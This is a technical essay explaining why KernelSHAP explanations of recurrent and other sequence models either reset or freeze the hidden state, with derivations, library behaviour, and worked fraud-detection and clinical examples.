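# Why KernelSHAP's perturbations fail on sequence models with a hidden state

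## Recurrent models, Shapley values and how KernelSHAP estimates them

KernelSHAP explains single predictions of a machine-learning model. It switches the features of one input on and off, records how the model's output changes, and uses those changes to estimate how much each feature contributed to the prediction. It needs only the model's outputs, so people apply it to models of almost any design, but recurrent neural networks, which process sequences, are a difficult case. For example, a bank might use such a network to score transfers for fraud. If the latest transfer on an account gets a high score, an analyst who has to decide whether to freeze the account will want to know which data produced that score. The answer may lie partly in the transfer and partly in earlier logins, password changes and payments. KernelSHAP, applied to the transfer alone, can credit only the transfer's features.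 Whether that makes the explanation wrong or just limited in scope depends on how the network stores the past and what KernelSHAP computes.

### Recurrence and the hidden state

A feed-forward network turns one input vector into an output and retains nothing afterwards. A recurrent network reads a sequence one event at a time, an event being the input at one step with all its features: a single login, say, or a single transfer with its amount, hour and destination. After each event the network updates a vector, the hidden state, and computes its output from that vector:

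$$h_t = G(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = F(h_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the event at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that event, and $y_t$ is the score. $G$ and $F$ are the same at every step, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value, usually all zeros. *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (2026) sets out the simplest version, in which $G$ multiplies the previous hidden state by one weight matrix and the current input by another, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The two matrices control how strongly the previous hidden state and the current input affect the new state.

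For three events, the score is $y_3 = F(G(G(G(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3))$. It depends on all three events, but on the first two only through $h_2$. The hidden state is the network's only record of earlier inputs, and it has the same number of entries however long the sequence is, so it is a lossy summary. Two different histories can lead to the same hidden state, after which the same later events produce the same scores.

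Most recurrent models used in practice have gated layers, either long short-term memory (LSTM) or gated recurrent units (GRU). A gate is a small learned function with values between 0 and 1 that sets, for each entry of the state, how much of the old content is kept and how much new content replaces it. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) describes a GRU's new state as a mixture of the old state and a newly computed candidate, in proportions set by an "update gate". When a second gate, the "reset gate", is close to zero, the unit computes its candidate as if the current event were the first in the sequence. An LSTM works similarly but keeps a separate memory cell alongside its output vector. Both vectors pass to the next step, so for an LSTM "hidden state" here means the two together.

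The gates depend on both the current input and the previous state. A transfer can therefore raise or lower the weight of everything before it, so the score is not simply the sum of separate contributions from past and present inputs.

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) describes a working fraud-detection model of this kind, built at the company Feedzai. Its input events are transactions, logins and "enrollments", meaning changes to account settings such as a new password. A GRU layer ($G$ in the notation above) processes them in order, and a feed-forward classifier ($F$) turns the hidden state into a score.

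### The Shapley value

The rule that KernelSHAP uses to share out a prediction is older than machine learning. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which a group of players earns something together and has to divide it. A function $v$ gives the earnings $v(S)$ of every possible coalition $S$, including the empty one. With $M$ players in a set $N$, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

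$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is player $i$'s marginal contribution, which is what the coalition $S$ gains when $i$ joins. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore averages what $i$ adds on joining over every order in which the players could arrive.

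A potter and a painter share a market stall. Working alone, the potter earns 60 euros a day selling plain bowls, and the painter earns 20 selling small pictures. Together they sell painted bowls and earn 120. If the potter arrives first, the potter adds 60 and the painter then adds 60. If the painter arrives first, the painter adds 20 and the potter then adds 100. Averaging over the two orders gives the potter 80 and the painter 40, which sums to the day's 120. Each gets half of the extra 40 euros they earn by working together.

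When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the features are the players and the prediction is the earnings. The function $v$, which this literature often calls the value function, gives the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. For the empty coalition, $v$ gives the base value, which is the output when everything the explainer can switch off is off. The Shapley values, here called attributions, divide the difference between the prediction and the base value among the features.

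The painter in the stall example can stay at home, but a network trained on ten numbers cannot run on six, so it is much less clear what it means for a feature to be absent. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) treats how to specify $v$ as the critical question in applying Shapley values to models, and most of the difficulties with sequences stem from it. The more familiar obstacle is the amount of computation, since ten features have 1,024 coalitions and thirty have more than a billion. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, put the practical limit for exact calculation at around ten features.

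### KernelSHAP step by step

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP to estimate Shapley values with less computation. For example, a transfer might have three features: an amount of 900 euros, a time of 3 in the morning, and a flag of 1 for a new payee.

KernelSHAP first represents each coalition as a vector $z$ of ones and zeros, with one entry per feature. The vector $(1, 0, 1)$ means that the amount and the payee flag are present and the hour is absent.

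The model cannot read such a vector, so a mapping $h_x$ turns it back into an ordinary input. (The letter is an accident of notation; the mapping $h_x$ has nothing to do with the hidden state $h_t$.) Features with a one keep their real values, and features with a zero take stand-in values from a baseline $b$. Bento and colleagues write this as

$$h_x(z) = x \odot z + b \odot (1 - z),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Common choices for $b$ are zeros and the average of each feature in the training data. If the average transfer is 120 euros at 2 in the afternoon to a known payee, the vector $(1, 0, 1)$ becomes a transfer of 900 euros at 2 in the afternoon to a new payee. The model $f$ scores this invented transfer, and the score $f(h_x(z))$ serves as $v(S)$.

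After doing this for many coalitions, KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the scores. The linear model has one coefficient for each feature and a constant $\phi_0$, and the fit minimises a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big[f(h_x(z)) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i\Big]^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions. The weight $\pi(z)$, called the Shapley kernel, depends only on the number of features present, $|z|$. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of 1/700, one seventieth as much. *KernelSHAP*, a guide by the software company Seldon to its own implementation, explains the intuition that we learn most about a feature by removing it alone or by removing everything else.

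The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. In effect, this forces the fit to be exact at those two points. The constant $\phi_0$ must equal the base value, and $\phi_0$ plus all the attributions must equal the real prediction.

Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the Shapley values when it uses this kernel. In the market stall example, the constant is 0, the two coefficients must sum to 120, and the two single-player coalitions, which earn 60 and 20, have equal weight. Coefficients of 60 and 20 would fit both earnings exactly but sum to only 80, so least squares adds half of the missing 40 to each, which gives the Shapley values of 80 and 40.

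KernelSHAP saves computation by running the model on a limited sample of coalitions instead of all of them. It draws the sample with probabilities that follow the kernel, then fits the regression to it. The SHAP library, the standard implementation, draws 2,048 coalitions plus two for every feature by default. Its current default also keeps only ten features in the regression, so its output differs a little from the pure method's when the input has many features.

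Covert and Lee (2020) proved in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the estimates converge to the exact Shapley values as the number of samples grows. They could not prove that the estimates are unbiased at a finite sample size, so they measured the bias. In 250 repeated runs on one prediction from a census income dataset, nearly all of the error was random variation and almost none was bias. Further examples from two other datasets showed the same pattern. More samples reduce the random variation but cannot correct a badly chosen $h_x$, because the estimates converge to the Shapley values of the game that $h_x$ defines.

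### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

The case for Shapley values over other ways of dividing a prediction among the input features rests on a theorem. Lundberg and Lee list three properties that an explanation should have.

- **Local accuracy**: the base value and the attributions add up to the model's actual output for the input in question.
- **Missingness**: a feature that was already absent from the original input gets an attribution of zero. For a complete row of data this has no practical effect.
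- **Consistency**: if someone changes the model so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, that feature's attribution does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley values are the only additive explanation with all three properties. The result goes back to Peyton Young's 1985 work on cooperative games. Young also required symmetry, which means that two players who contribute equally to every coalition receive equal shares. Lundberg and Lee argued that consistency already implies symmetry.

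It does not. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample. Take a model with an output of 3 when two features are both present, 1 when either is present alone, and 0 when both are absent. Now remove the features in a fixed order and credit each with the drop that follows. The first feature gets 2 and the second gets 1, although the two are interchangeable; the Shapley values are 1.5 each. This fixed-order rule satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, so those three properties cannot single out the Shapley values. Van Batenburg also shows that the formula as printed in the theorem has the wrong weights, so that its attributions can fail to add up to the prediction. (The formula for $\phi_i$ above has the right ones.)

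Van Batenburg repairs both faults by adding a symmetry condition, restating consistency so that it concerns only the features present in the input, and correcting the weights, and then proves the theorem in full. These repairs have no downside for KernelSHAP users. But the repaired proof, like the original statement, takes the mapping $h_x$ as fixed from the start.

### What a missing feature stands for

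Lundberg and Lee did have a particular mapping in mind, and they reached the computable version of it through a chain of approximations. The starting point is a conditional expectation. If only the features in $S$ are known, then $v(S)$ should be the model's average output over all inputs that share those known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

For a 900-euro transfer with the hour unknown, this means averaging over the hours at which people make 900-euro transfers. Computing this average requires the distribution of the absent features given the present ones, which is rarely available.

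The next step is to assume that the features are independent. The absent features can then take their values from the training data at large, whatever the present features happen to be, and the hours come from transfers of every size. Aas and colleagues write the resulting estimate as a plain average over $K$ rows of training data,

$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big),$$

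where $x^{(k)}_{\bar S}$ holds the values of the absent features in row $k$.

The last step is to assume the model is linear. For a linear model, the average of the outputs equals the output at the average input, so one can replace each absent feature with its mean and run the model once per coalition. These means form the single baseline vector $b$ in the earlier formula for $h_x$.

Users of the library choose between the last two versions, perhaps without noticing, when they supply a "background dataset". According to the SHAP documentation, the program replaces an absent feature with that feature's values in this dataset. If the dataset is a sample of real rows, the calculation assumes independence but not linearity. A single row of averages gives the plug-in version, and a single row of zeros sets absent features to zero.

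An example from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) clearly shows how much the choice matters. A model takes two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and computes $y^2$, so $x$ has no effect on the output. Almost all the data consist of the pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ in equal numbers, and a third pair, $(5, 5)$, is extremely rare. The prediction to explain is 25, the output for $(5, 5)$. Sundararajan and Najmi work out the conditional version, and the other two can be calculated from the same data.

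| Treatment of absent features | Base value | Attribution to $x$ | Attribution to $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 2.5 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Independence assumed, outputs averaged | 2.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Averages plugged in | 2.25 | 0 | 22.75 |

Under the conditional expectation, $x$ gets half the credit although the model ignores it, because $x = 5$ implies $y = 5$ in these data. Under the other two treatments, $x$ gets no credit, but they require running the model on pairs such as $(5, 1)$ that never occur in the data. All three rows are correct Shapley values, each for a different game.

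Researchers disagree about which game is the right one. Aas and colleagues take the conditional expectation as the target. They argue that assuming independence can make explanations "very wrong", and they extend KernelSHAP to reduce this error. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the credit given to $x$ the defect, and prefer an explicit baseline. The versions agree only when the features are independent and the model is linear, in which case each attribution is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. A recurrent network that reads account histories meets neither condition, because its gates make it nonlinear and successive events on one account are strongly dependent.

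### The choice that the theorem leaves open

Lundberg and Lee state their uniqueness result "for a given simplified input mapping" $h_x$. Once $h_x$ is fixed, only one division of the prediction has the desired properties, but the theorem gives no reason to choose one $h_x$ over another. Sundararajan and Najmi go further and argue that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That seems too strong, since the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing the credit within a given game, even though it doesn't justify the choice of game.

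The user studies in the 2017 paper don't settle the matter either. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the output of very simple models among the inputs, such as a sickness score that depends on fever and cough. The answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with two rival methods. But absence had an obvious meaning in that test, namely that the patient has no fever, so the participants never had to judge whether a baseline was sensible.

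The SHAP library expects a function that takes a table, with one row per sample and one column per feature, and returns the model's outputs. A recurrent network does not naturally come in that form, so a programmer has to write a wrapper around it as well as choose stand-in values. The wrapper determines which inputs KernelSHAP can remove and what happens to the hidden state when it does. If the row contains only the latest event, no coalition can remove an earlier one, which underlies the complaint by Bento and colleagues that KernelSHAP does not fit sequential settings. Such a wrapper still defines a game, and the regression still returns attributions that add up exactly to the difference between the wrapped function's output and its base value. A correct sum is therefore not evidence that the wrapper handled the past correctly.

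## Two ways an explainer can ignore the hidden state

A wrapper that shows KernelSHAP only the latest event still has to give the network a hidden state, because the update $G$ takes both the event and the state before it. In practice the wrapper supplies either the starting value $h_0$, as if the account had no history, or the real state $h_{t-1}$, which stays constant while KernelSHAP changes the event. The complaint that KernelSHAP ignores the hidden state can refer to either. If the wrapper supplies $h_0$, KernelSHAP explains a score that the network never gave the account. Supplying $h_{t-1}$ lets KernelSHAP explain the right score, but it cannot credit any earlier event.

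### The two value functions

Write $x_t^S$ for the latest event with the features in $S$ at their real values and the rest at the baseline $b$. A reset-state explanation uses the value function

$$v_{\text{reset}}(S) = F\big(G(h_0,\, x_t^S)\big),$$

and a frozen-state explanation uses

$$v_{\text{frozen}}(S) = F\big(G(h_{t-1},\, x_t^S)\big).$$

The attributions add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one, so

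$$\sum_i \phi_i^{\text{reset}} = F(G(h_0, x_t)) - F(G(h_0, b)), \qquad \sum_i \phi_i^{\text{frozen}} = y_t - F(G(h_{t-1}, b)).$$

When the explainer resets the hidden state, the base value is the score of a single baseline event, such as an average transfer. The attributions add up to the difference between that value and the score of the latest transfer alone. Earlier events affect neither score, so two accounts with different histories and the same latest transfer get identical explanations, even if the network scored one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1.

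With a frozen state, the base value and the attributions sum to the real prediction $y_t$. The base value is the score the network would have given if an average transfer had followed the real history. It therefore differs from account to account, and a run of suspicious logins can raise it. An analyst may infer from a high base value that something in the history matters, but the explanation does not divide that value among the earlier events.

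The history also affects the frozen-state attributions. Suppose the gates make the network more sensitive to large amounts after a password change. The password change is present in every coalition, so the amount gets full credit for an effect that needed both. A reset-state explanation leaves out this joint effect.

In the market stall example, the potter stands for the history and the painter for the latest event. The potter earns 60 euros alone, the painter earns 20 alone, and together they earn 120.

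| Treatment of the potter | Base value | Painter's share | Potter's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always absent (reset state) | 0 | 20 | none | 20 |
| Always present (frozen state) | 60 | 60 | none, but included in the base value | 120 |
| Switched on and off like the painter | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 |

The painter's three shares differ only because working together brings in extra money. A network where $F$ and $G$ are both linear has no equivalent of that extra money. The old state adds the same constant to every coalition's score, and the constant cancels out of every marginal contribution, so the reset-state and frozen-state attributions are equal and only the base values differ. The two explanations are also the same for the first event of any sequence, where $h_{t-1}$ is $h_0$. For later events in a gated network, they will generally disagree.

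### How a table of rows resets the state

Programmers can reset the state unintentionally because much KernelSHAP software, including SHAP, works with two-dimensional tables. Seldon's implementation also takes its background data in that layout. MindSpore, a machine-learning framework from Huawei, has a KernelSHAP wrapper that raises an error if the input isn't two-dimensional.

Sequence data have a third dimension, the steps within each sequence. If a programmer has a table of events, with one row per transfer or login, the software will accept the rows as they are. KernelSHAP then treats each row as a complete input. It makes a few thousand altered copies of the row, and the wrapper passes each copy to the network as a one-step sequence, so the network starts every copy from $h_0$.

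The program gives no warning when the hidden state is missing. PyTorch's *LSTM* reference page lists zeros as the default for both the initial hidden state and the initial memory cell. In the forum thread *Feeding None as hidden state to LSTM/GRU*, a user who had passed an empty value as the state expected an error, and learned that the library substitutes zeros on purpose. An answer in *Question about stateful in RNN layers* explains that Keras, another machine-learning library, in its normal setting also starts a layer from zeros at every call unless the programmer captures the state and passes it back in. This default is sensible because a complete sequence does start from $h_0$, and it causes trouble only when the caller passes the end of a sequence as if it were the whole.

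PyTorch's LSTM accepts a two-dimensional input, which it treats as a single sequence with one event per row. If the programmer forgets to mark each altered copy of a transfer as a separate sequence, the network processes thousands of copies as one long history. It can still return one score per row, so the output looks normal, but each score depends on the rows above it, which leaves KernelSHAP without a proper value function.

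Keras can produce a similar mixture through its optional "stateful" setting, which uses the final states from one batch as the starting states for the next. This setting is meant for data in which each sample continues the corresponding sample in the previous batch, but KernelSHAP's altered copies do not continue one another. In both cases, a coalition's score depends on the order in which the program evaluates the coalitions, so $v(S)$ has no fixed value for Shapley's formula to average.

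### Ferreira's repair

Ferreira (2019) encountered the ordinary reset and published a fix in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks on multivariate time series*. The test case was a synthetic dataset of four patients, each with a series of clinic visits. Each visit has four variables, Var0 to Var3, and a label, which could represent symptoms and a disease. Ferreira built the data so that the label is usually positive when Var2 and Var3 fall below certain levels. Var0 follows the same pattern with a weaker effect, and Var1 is essentially random.

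A recurrent network trained on three of the patients predicted the label well. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.96 on those three patients and 1 on the fourth.

Ferreira then ran the SHAP library's KernelSHAP on the network, using the whole dataset both as background data and as the visits to explain. The base value and attributions for a visit should sum to the network's output, but they did not for the patient whose figures the article shows. Ferreira traced the mismatch largely to the table format, which gave the network each visit as a separate sequence of length one, so it could not use its memory.

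Ferreira repaired this by changing the library's own code. When the modified version detects a recurrent network, it processes each patient's sequence separately and passes along the hidden state from the earlier visits. The sums then matched the real outputs. By this description, the change turned a reset-state explanation into a frozen-state one.

Lundberg and Lee's method satisfies local accuracy for whatever function it receives, and *utils kernelshap*, source code from an R implementation, writes the requirement into the regression as a constraint. The unmodified explainer's attributions would therefore have added up correctly to the network's output on one-visit sequences. Ferreira compared them with the network's output on full sequences, so it is not quite right to call the original mismatch a breach of local accuracy, as Ferreira does.

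The comparison is still a good test for a reset. If the sum differs from the score the deployed model gave, the wrapper has probably changed the function. The test cannot detect a frozen state, because the full coalition then reproduces the real prediction, however much of it is due to earlier events.

The repaired explainer ranked the variables in roughly the order of importance Ferreira had designed, with Var2 and Var3 first, then Var0, and Var1 well below the rest. Even with more than four patients, this ranking would be weak evidence for the repair, because Ferreira gives no ranking from the unmodified explainer for comparison. A reset-state explanation might have produced the same order, since the label at a visit depends mostly on Var2 and Var3 at that visit.

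KernelSHAP scores every coalition once for each row of background data, so Ferreira also tried replacing the background dataset with a single row of zeros, which is the average of each variable if the variables are standardised. The results were similar, except that Var3, which Ferreira had meant to be the most important variable, moved slightly ahead of Var2, and Var1 gained some importance but stayed last.

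The time saved by using a zero baseline mattered more on real data. Ferreira trained an LSTM on check-ups of over 1,000 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually weakens the muscles, including those used for breathing. The model predicted whether a patient would need non-invasive ventilation within three months. Using the zero baseline, Ferreira needed about 5 hours on a 12-core machine to explain the predictions for 183 patients, with up to 20 visits each and 47 features. Ferreira estimated that 50 background samples would have taken about 27 hours. The seven most important features all concerned respiratory symptoms, which is plausible for this prediction, but Ferreira describes the results as preliminary and could not share the data.

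The modified explainer still gave no attribution to earlier visits, and Ferreira acknowledges this. The article proposes a separate score for them:

$$\tanh\big(4\,(0.7\,o + 0.3\,d)\big).$$

Here $o$ is the change in the final output from including the visit instead of deleting it, and $d$ is the change in the output when the visit first arrived. The tanh keeps the score between −1 and 1. If both changes are 25 percentage points, the score is about 0.76. Computing these scores for the 183 patients took around a minute.

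Unlike attributions, the scores do not add up to a meaningful total, so a doctor could not read them as shares of the prediction. Ferreira had considered treating whole visits as features in KernelSHAP, but decided against it because it would be slow and because patient histories with several visits missing seemed unrealistic.

### How a wrapper freezes the state

A programmer can freeze the state without changing the explainer's code. In Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, KernelSHAP has a parameter called `additional_forward_args` for anything the model needs besides the inputs being explained. Captum passes these arguments to every run of the model and computes no attributions for them. Supplying $h_{t-1}$ this way gives exactly $v_{\text{frozen}}$.

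If the software has no such parameter, a wrapper can do the same. The programmer runs the network over the earlier events once, stores the state, and writes a function that applies $F(G(h_{t-1}, \cdot))$ to each row. The explainer receives an ordinary function of a table, so the wrapper works with any of the two-dimensional interfaces described above.

The forum thread *Passing hidden state through LayerIntegratedGradients* contains both solutions. A user tried to explain an LSTM text model with a different Captum method, but the program stopped because the model required a hidden state as an argument. The reply suggested either hiding the argument in a wrapper or using `additional_forward_args`.

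Both suggestions get the program running and keep the state out of the attributions, but neither determines which state the programmer should supply. Zeros are correct for a model that receives a complete text in one call, because nothing precedes the text. If the model receives only the latest event, zeros give a reset-state explanation and the stored state gives a frozen-state one, even though the two programs may differ in a single value.

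### Which models are affected

Whether either error occurs depends on what the explainer passes to the model in one call, not simply on the use of a recurrent network. If the call includes everything the prediction depends on, the explainer can switch off any part of it.

Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, treat an LSTM this way, as a function of a complete window of recent steps. With $N$ features and $W$ steps, the coalition vector has $N \times W$ entries, one for each feature at each step. Zhu and Chollet's Keras guide, *Working with RNNs*, describes a recurrent layer as a loop over the steps of a sequence. When each call passes the whole window, the loop restarts for each coalition and builds the hidden state from the altered window, so no state remains outside the explained input.

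The disadvantage is the number of features. An ALS patient with 20 visits and 47 features per visit would have 940 entries, and SHAP's default settings would sample 3,928 of the $2^{940}$ coalitions. Villani and colleagues warn that long windows make KernelSHAP impossible to compute, because the coefficient in the kernel becomes too small for the computer to represent. That problem seems avoidable, since Captum first draws the number of features to keep and then picks a random coalition of that size, which gives the right probabilities without calculating the coefficient. But the sampling would still be sparse.

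A model can lose its past in the same way without having any hidden state. An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series as a constant plus a weighted sum of the last $W$ values. Villani and colleagues prove that, when the explainer can switch off every one of those values, each gets the attribution

$$\phi_{t-w} = \beta_{t-w}\,\big(y_{t-w} - y^{*}_{t-w}\big),$$

where $\beta_{t-w}$ is its weight in the model and $y^{*}_{t-w}$ is its stand-in value. Now suppose a wrapper stores the older values and lets the explainer change only the newest. The newest value keeps the same attribution, because the model is linear, and the contributions of all the others move into the base value. This is a frozen-state explanation in all but name.

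Whole-window explanations are currently used to explain predicted failures in mobile networks. The system described in *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) estimates a Shapley value for every observation in the time series by adding that observation to random subsets of the others and averaging the change in the output. Its sampling method differs from KernelSHAP's, but it gives earlier observations their own attributions.

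A window is sufficient only if the model starts it from $h_0$. If a program carries the state over from one window to the next, as Keras's stateful layers do, the prediction also depends on earlier events that the explained input leaves out. A stored state is harmless if the program recomputes it whenever an earlier event changes. For their TimeSHAP software, Bento and colleagues require a function that accepts whole sequences, in an array of sequences by steps by features, and recommend that it also return its hidden state to save computation.

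State-space models are a newer family of sequence models that update a state at each step, much as a recurrent network does. They can have either interface with the same weights. *Damba-ST* (2025) explains that these models commonly process a sequence in parallel during training, as a convolution, and switch to a recurrent mode to generate outputs step by step. In the recurrent mode, according to *BlackMamba* (2024), the model uses only its recurrent state to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). An explainer can alter any token if it calls the model on the full sequence, but if it calls the step-by-step version, it receives the past as a finished state and has to reset, freeze or recompute it.

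The same reasoning applies to Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, although they have no recurrent hidden state. When a Transformer generates text, the software usually stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them. An explainer that alters only the newest token and reuses this store holds the past fixed. If it starts with an empty store, it treats the newest token as the entire text. Unlike a hidden state, which is a fixed-size summary, the store grows with the text and has separate entries for each token. But those entries come from the real earlier tokens, so altering an earlier token has no effect on the explanation unless the software recomputes the entries.

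## The argument that the attributions describe the wrong data

The best-known statement of the complaint comes from Bento and colleagues. They write that KernelSHAP changes only the explained instance and ignores the hidden state, so the data that receive the attributions do not match "the data the model actually relies on". That one sentence compresses an argument with several steps:

1. The prediction depends on earlier events, because the hidden state carries information from them.
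2. KernelSHAP's coalitions switch only the features of the latest event on and off.
3. The wrapper must therefore either delete the past, by resetting the hidden state, or hold it constant, by freezing it.
4. People who read the attributions take them as an account of what the prediction rested on.
5. The attributions therefore mislead those readers about which data produced the score.

Step 3 follows from step 2 because the network cannot run without some hidden state. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are claims about particular models, programs and people, and any of them can be false in a given case. Even when all three are true, how badly the attributions are affected depends on how the model combines the past with the present. A very small model is enough to show this.

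### One transfer, two models

Suppose each event on a bank account has two features. The first, $e$, is 1 if the event changes the account's settings, and the second, $a$, is 1 if the event is a large transfer. The network remembers a single fact about the past, which is whether anyone has ever changed the settings:

$$m_t = \max(m_{t-1}, e_t), \qquad m_0 = 0.$$

The hidden state consists of $m_t$ and a copy of the current $a_t$, which the next event overwrites. Two models turn this state into a fraud score:

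$$\text{Model A: } y_t = 0.1 + 0.2\,a_t + 0.6\,m_t, \qquad \text{Model B: } y_t = 0.1 + 0.2\,a_t + 0.6\,m_t a_t.$$

In Model A, a settings change raises the score of every later event. In Model B, it raises only the scores of large transfers.

The account has three events, written as pairs $(e, a)$: a settings change $(1,0)$, an ordinary login $(0,0)$ and a large transfer $(0,1)$. Both models score the transfer at 0.9.

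When KernelSHAP explains the transfer with zeros as the baseline, $e$ gets an attribution of zero, because the transfer's own $e$ is already 0 and replacing it with the baseline changes nothing. The attribution of $a$ is therefore the score with the large transfer minus the score without it.

If the wrapper resets the state, the network loses the information about the settings change, and the two models behave identically. Both give 0.1 without the transfer and 0.3 with it. KernelSHAP therefore attributes 0.2 to the transfer, and the explanation adds up to 0.3, which leaves out the other 0.6 of the real score.

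If the wrapper freezes the state, the settings change is present in every coalition. Both models give 0.9 with the transfer. Without it, Model A gives 0.7 and Model B gives 0.1. These are the base values, so the transfer's attribution is 0.2 for Model A and 0.8 for Model B.

Both models would have scored the transfer at 0.3 if nobody had changed the settings, so the change raised both scores by 0.6. Model A's frozen-state explanation includes that 0.6 in the base value, and Model B's attributes it to the transfer. An analyst who compares an explanation's total with the real score will catch the reset, because the total is 0.3 and the real score is 0.9. Both frozen-state explanations pass this check because they add up to 0.9.

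The frozen-state numbers are arithmetically correct. With the settings already changed, the transfer raised Model B's score from 0.1 to 0.9. But it would be wrong to attribute the 0.8 increase to the transfer alone and tell the customer that the bank blocked the account because of a large payment. The same payment from an account with no settings change would have scored 0.3.

With Model A, the more likely mistake is to overlook the base value. In an ordinary SHAP explanation of tabular data, the base value is the average output over a background dataset and is the same for every prediction. A reader used to that could mistake 0.7 for the score of a typical account, when it is the score of this account's history followed by an empty event.

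### Swapping the history

Rerunning the explainer with the same latest event but a different history shows where the explanation assigns the influence of earlier events. When two ordinary logins replace the original history, both models score the transfer at 0.3.

| Explanation | Base value, settings changed | Transfer, settings changed | Base value, two logins | Transfer, two logins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
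| Reset state, either model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Frozen state, Model A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Frozen state, Model B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

As expected, the reset-state explanation is the same for both accounts. Model A's frozen attribution also stays at 0.2, and only the base value changes. In Model B, the base value does not change, but the transfer's attribution falls by 0.6 even though the transfer is the same.

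The swap therefore reveals a frozen state, which the sum check cannot do. It also takes little computation. Two runs of the model show how much the score depends on the history, and the explainer has to run again only to show where that dependence appears in the explanation.

However, a single swap can mislead, so it is safer to try several histories. If the replacement history had been a login followed by a settings change, both models would still have scored the transfer at 0.9, and the history would have seemed irrelevant.

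### How much the model relies on its memory

A hidden state lets a model depend on the past but does not guarantee that it will. If the trained gates discard nearly all of the old state at every step, resetting the state does little harm.

This can be made exact. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference in score that any two histories can produce for the same latest event, whichever of its features are at their baseline values, and count the empty history as one of them. Exchanging one state for another changes each score by at most $\varepsilon$, and therefore each marginal contribution by at most $2\varepsilon$. Attributions are weighted averages of marginal contributions, so

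$$\big|\phi_i^{\text{frozen}} - \phi_i^{\text{reset}}\big| \le 2\varepsilon.$$

If the history can never move the score by more than 0.01, the two explanations differ by at most 0.02 on any feature. But they can also agree when the history has a large effect. In Model A, the history can move the score by 0.6, yet the reset-state and frozen-state attributions to the transfer are both 0.2, because the model adds the effects of the past and the present.

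Nobody can check every possible history, so in practice $\varepsilon$ has to come from a sample of swaps, which gives only a lower estimate.

Evidence from trained networks suggests that many use their memory, to varying degrees. In Bento and colleagues' fraud model, the latest event accounted for only 41% of the score on average, although they cite earlier work for the view that recurrent models seldom retain information from the distant past. They add that other post-hoc methods, which explain a model after its training, would have given that event 100%. A method that covers only the latest event does give it 100% of the attributions, but not always 100% of the score. In Model A, the frozen attributions cover 0.2 of a score of 0.9, and a reader can see from the base value that most of the score came from elsewhere.

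In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) examined LSTMs that forecast a temperature in weather data, an oil temperature and an exchange rate from the previous 24 steps. They estimated a Shapley value for every feature at every step, representing its share of the reduction in forecast error. They then averaged the positions of the influential inputs, weighted by the size of their Shapley values. The oldest step is 0 and the newest is 23, so influence spread evenly over the window would give an average of 11.5.

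The values for the three LSTMs were 12.5, 12.6 and 14.3, and most of the profiles over time were nearly flat. An explanation of the last step alone would have left out most of what these networks used. Zhao and colleagues also tested small Transformers and linear models on the same data, and found that no design consistently favoured recent inputs more than the others did. They trained one tuned version of each design per dataset, so this is weak evidence about architectures in general, but it is a good reason to measure how much a model relies on the past instead of assuming it from the type of network.

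### The whole sequence as one input

The claim that the coalitions switch only the latest event's features is true of a wrapper that passes KernelSHAP only that event. Explanations that cover the whole window avoid this restriction by flattening the sequence into one long row of players.

Before proposing their own method in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) acknowledge that nothing prevents anyone from computing a Shapley value for every input of a recurrent network at every time step. The SHAP library's demonstration *Keras LSTM for IMDB Sentiment Classification* does much the same with DeepExplainer, a different algorithm from KernelSHAP. The model reads film reviews of up to 80 words, and the explainer receives the whole review, so "feature 0" is its first word.

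KernelSHAP's mathematics also applies to sequence models. Villani and colleagues argued that a linear model cannot account for time and replaced it with a vector autoregression, a standard linear model for several related time series. But their proof of convergence relies on ordinary least squares fitting both models in the same way, so in effect they ran the usual regression with one column for each feature at each step.

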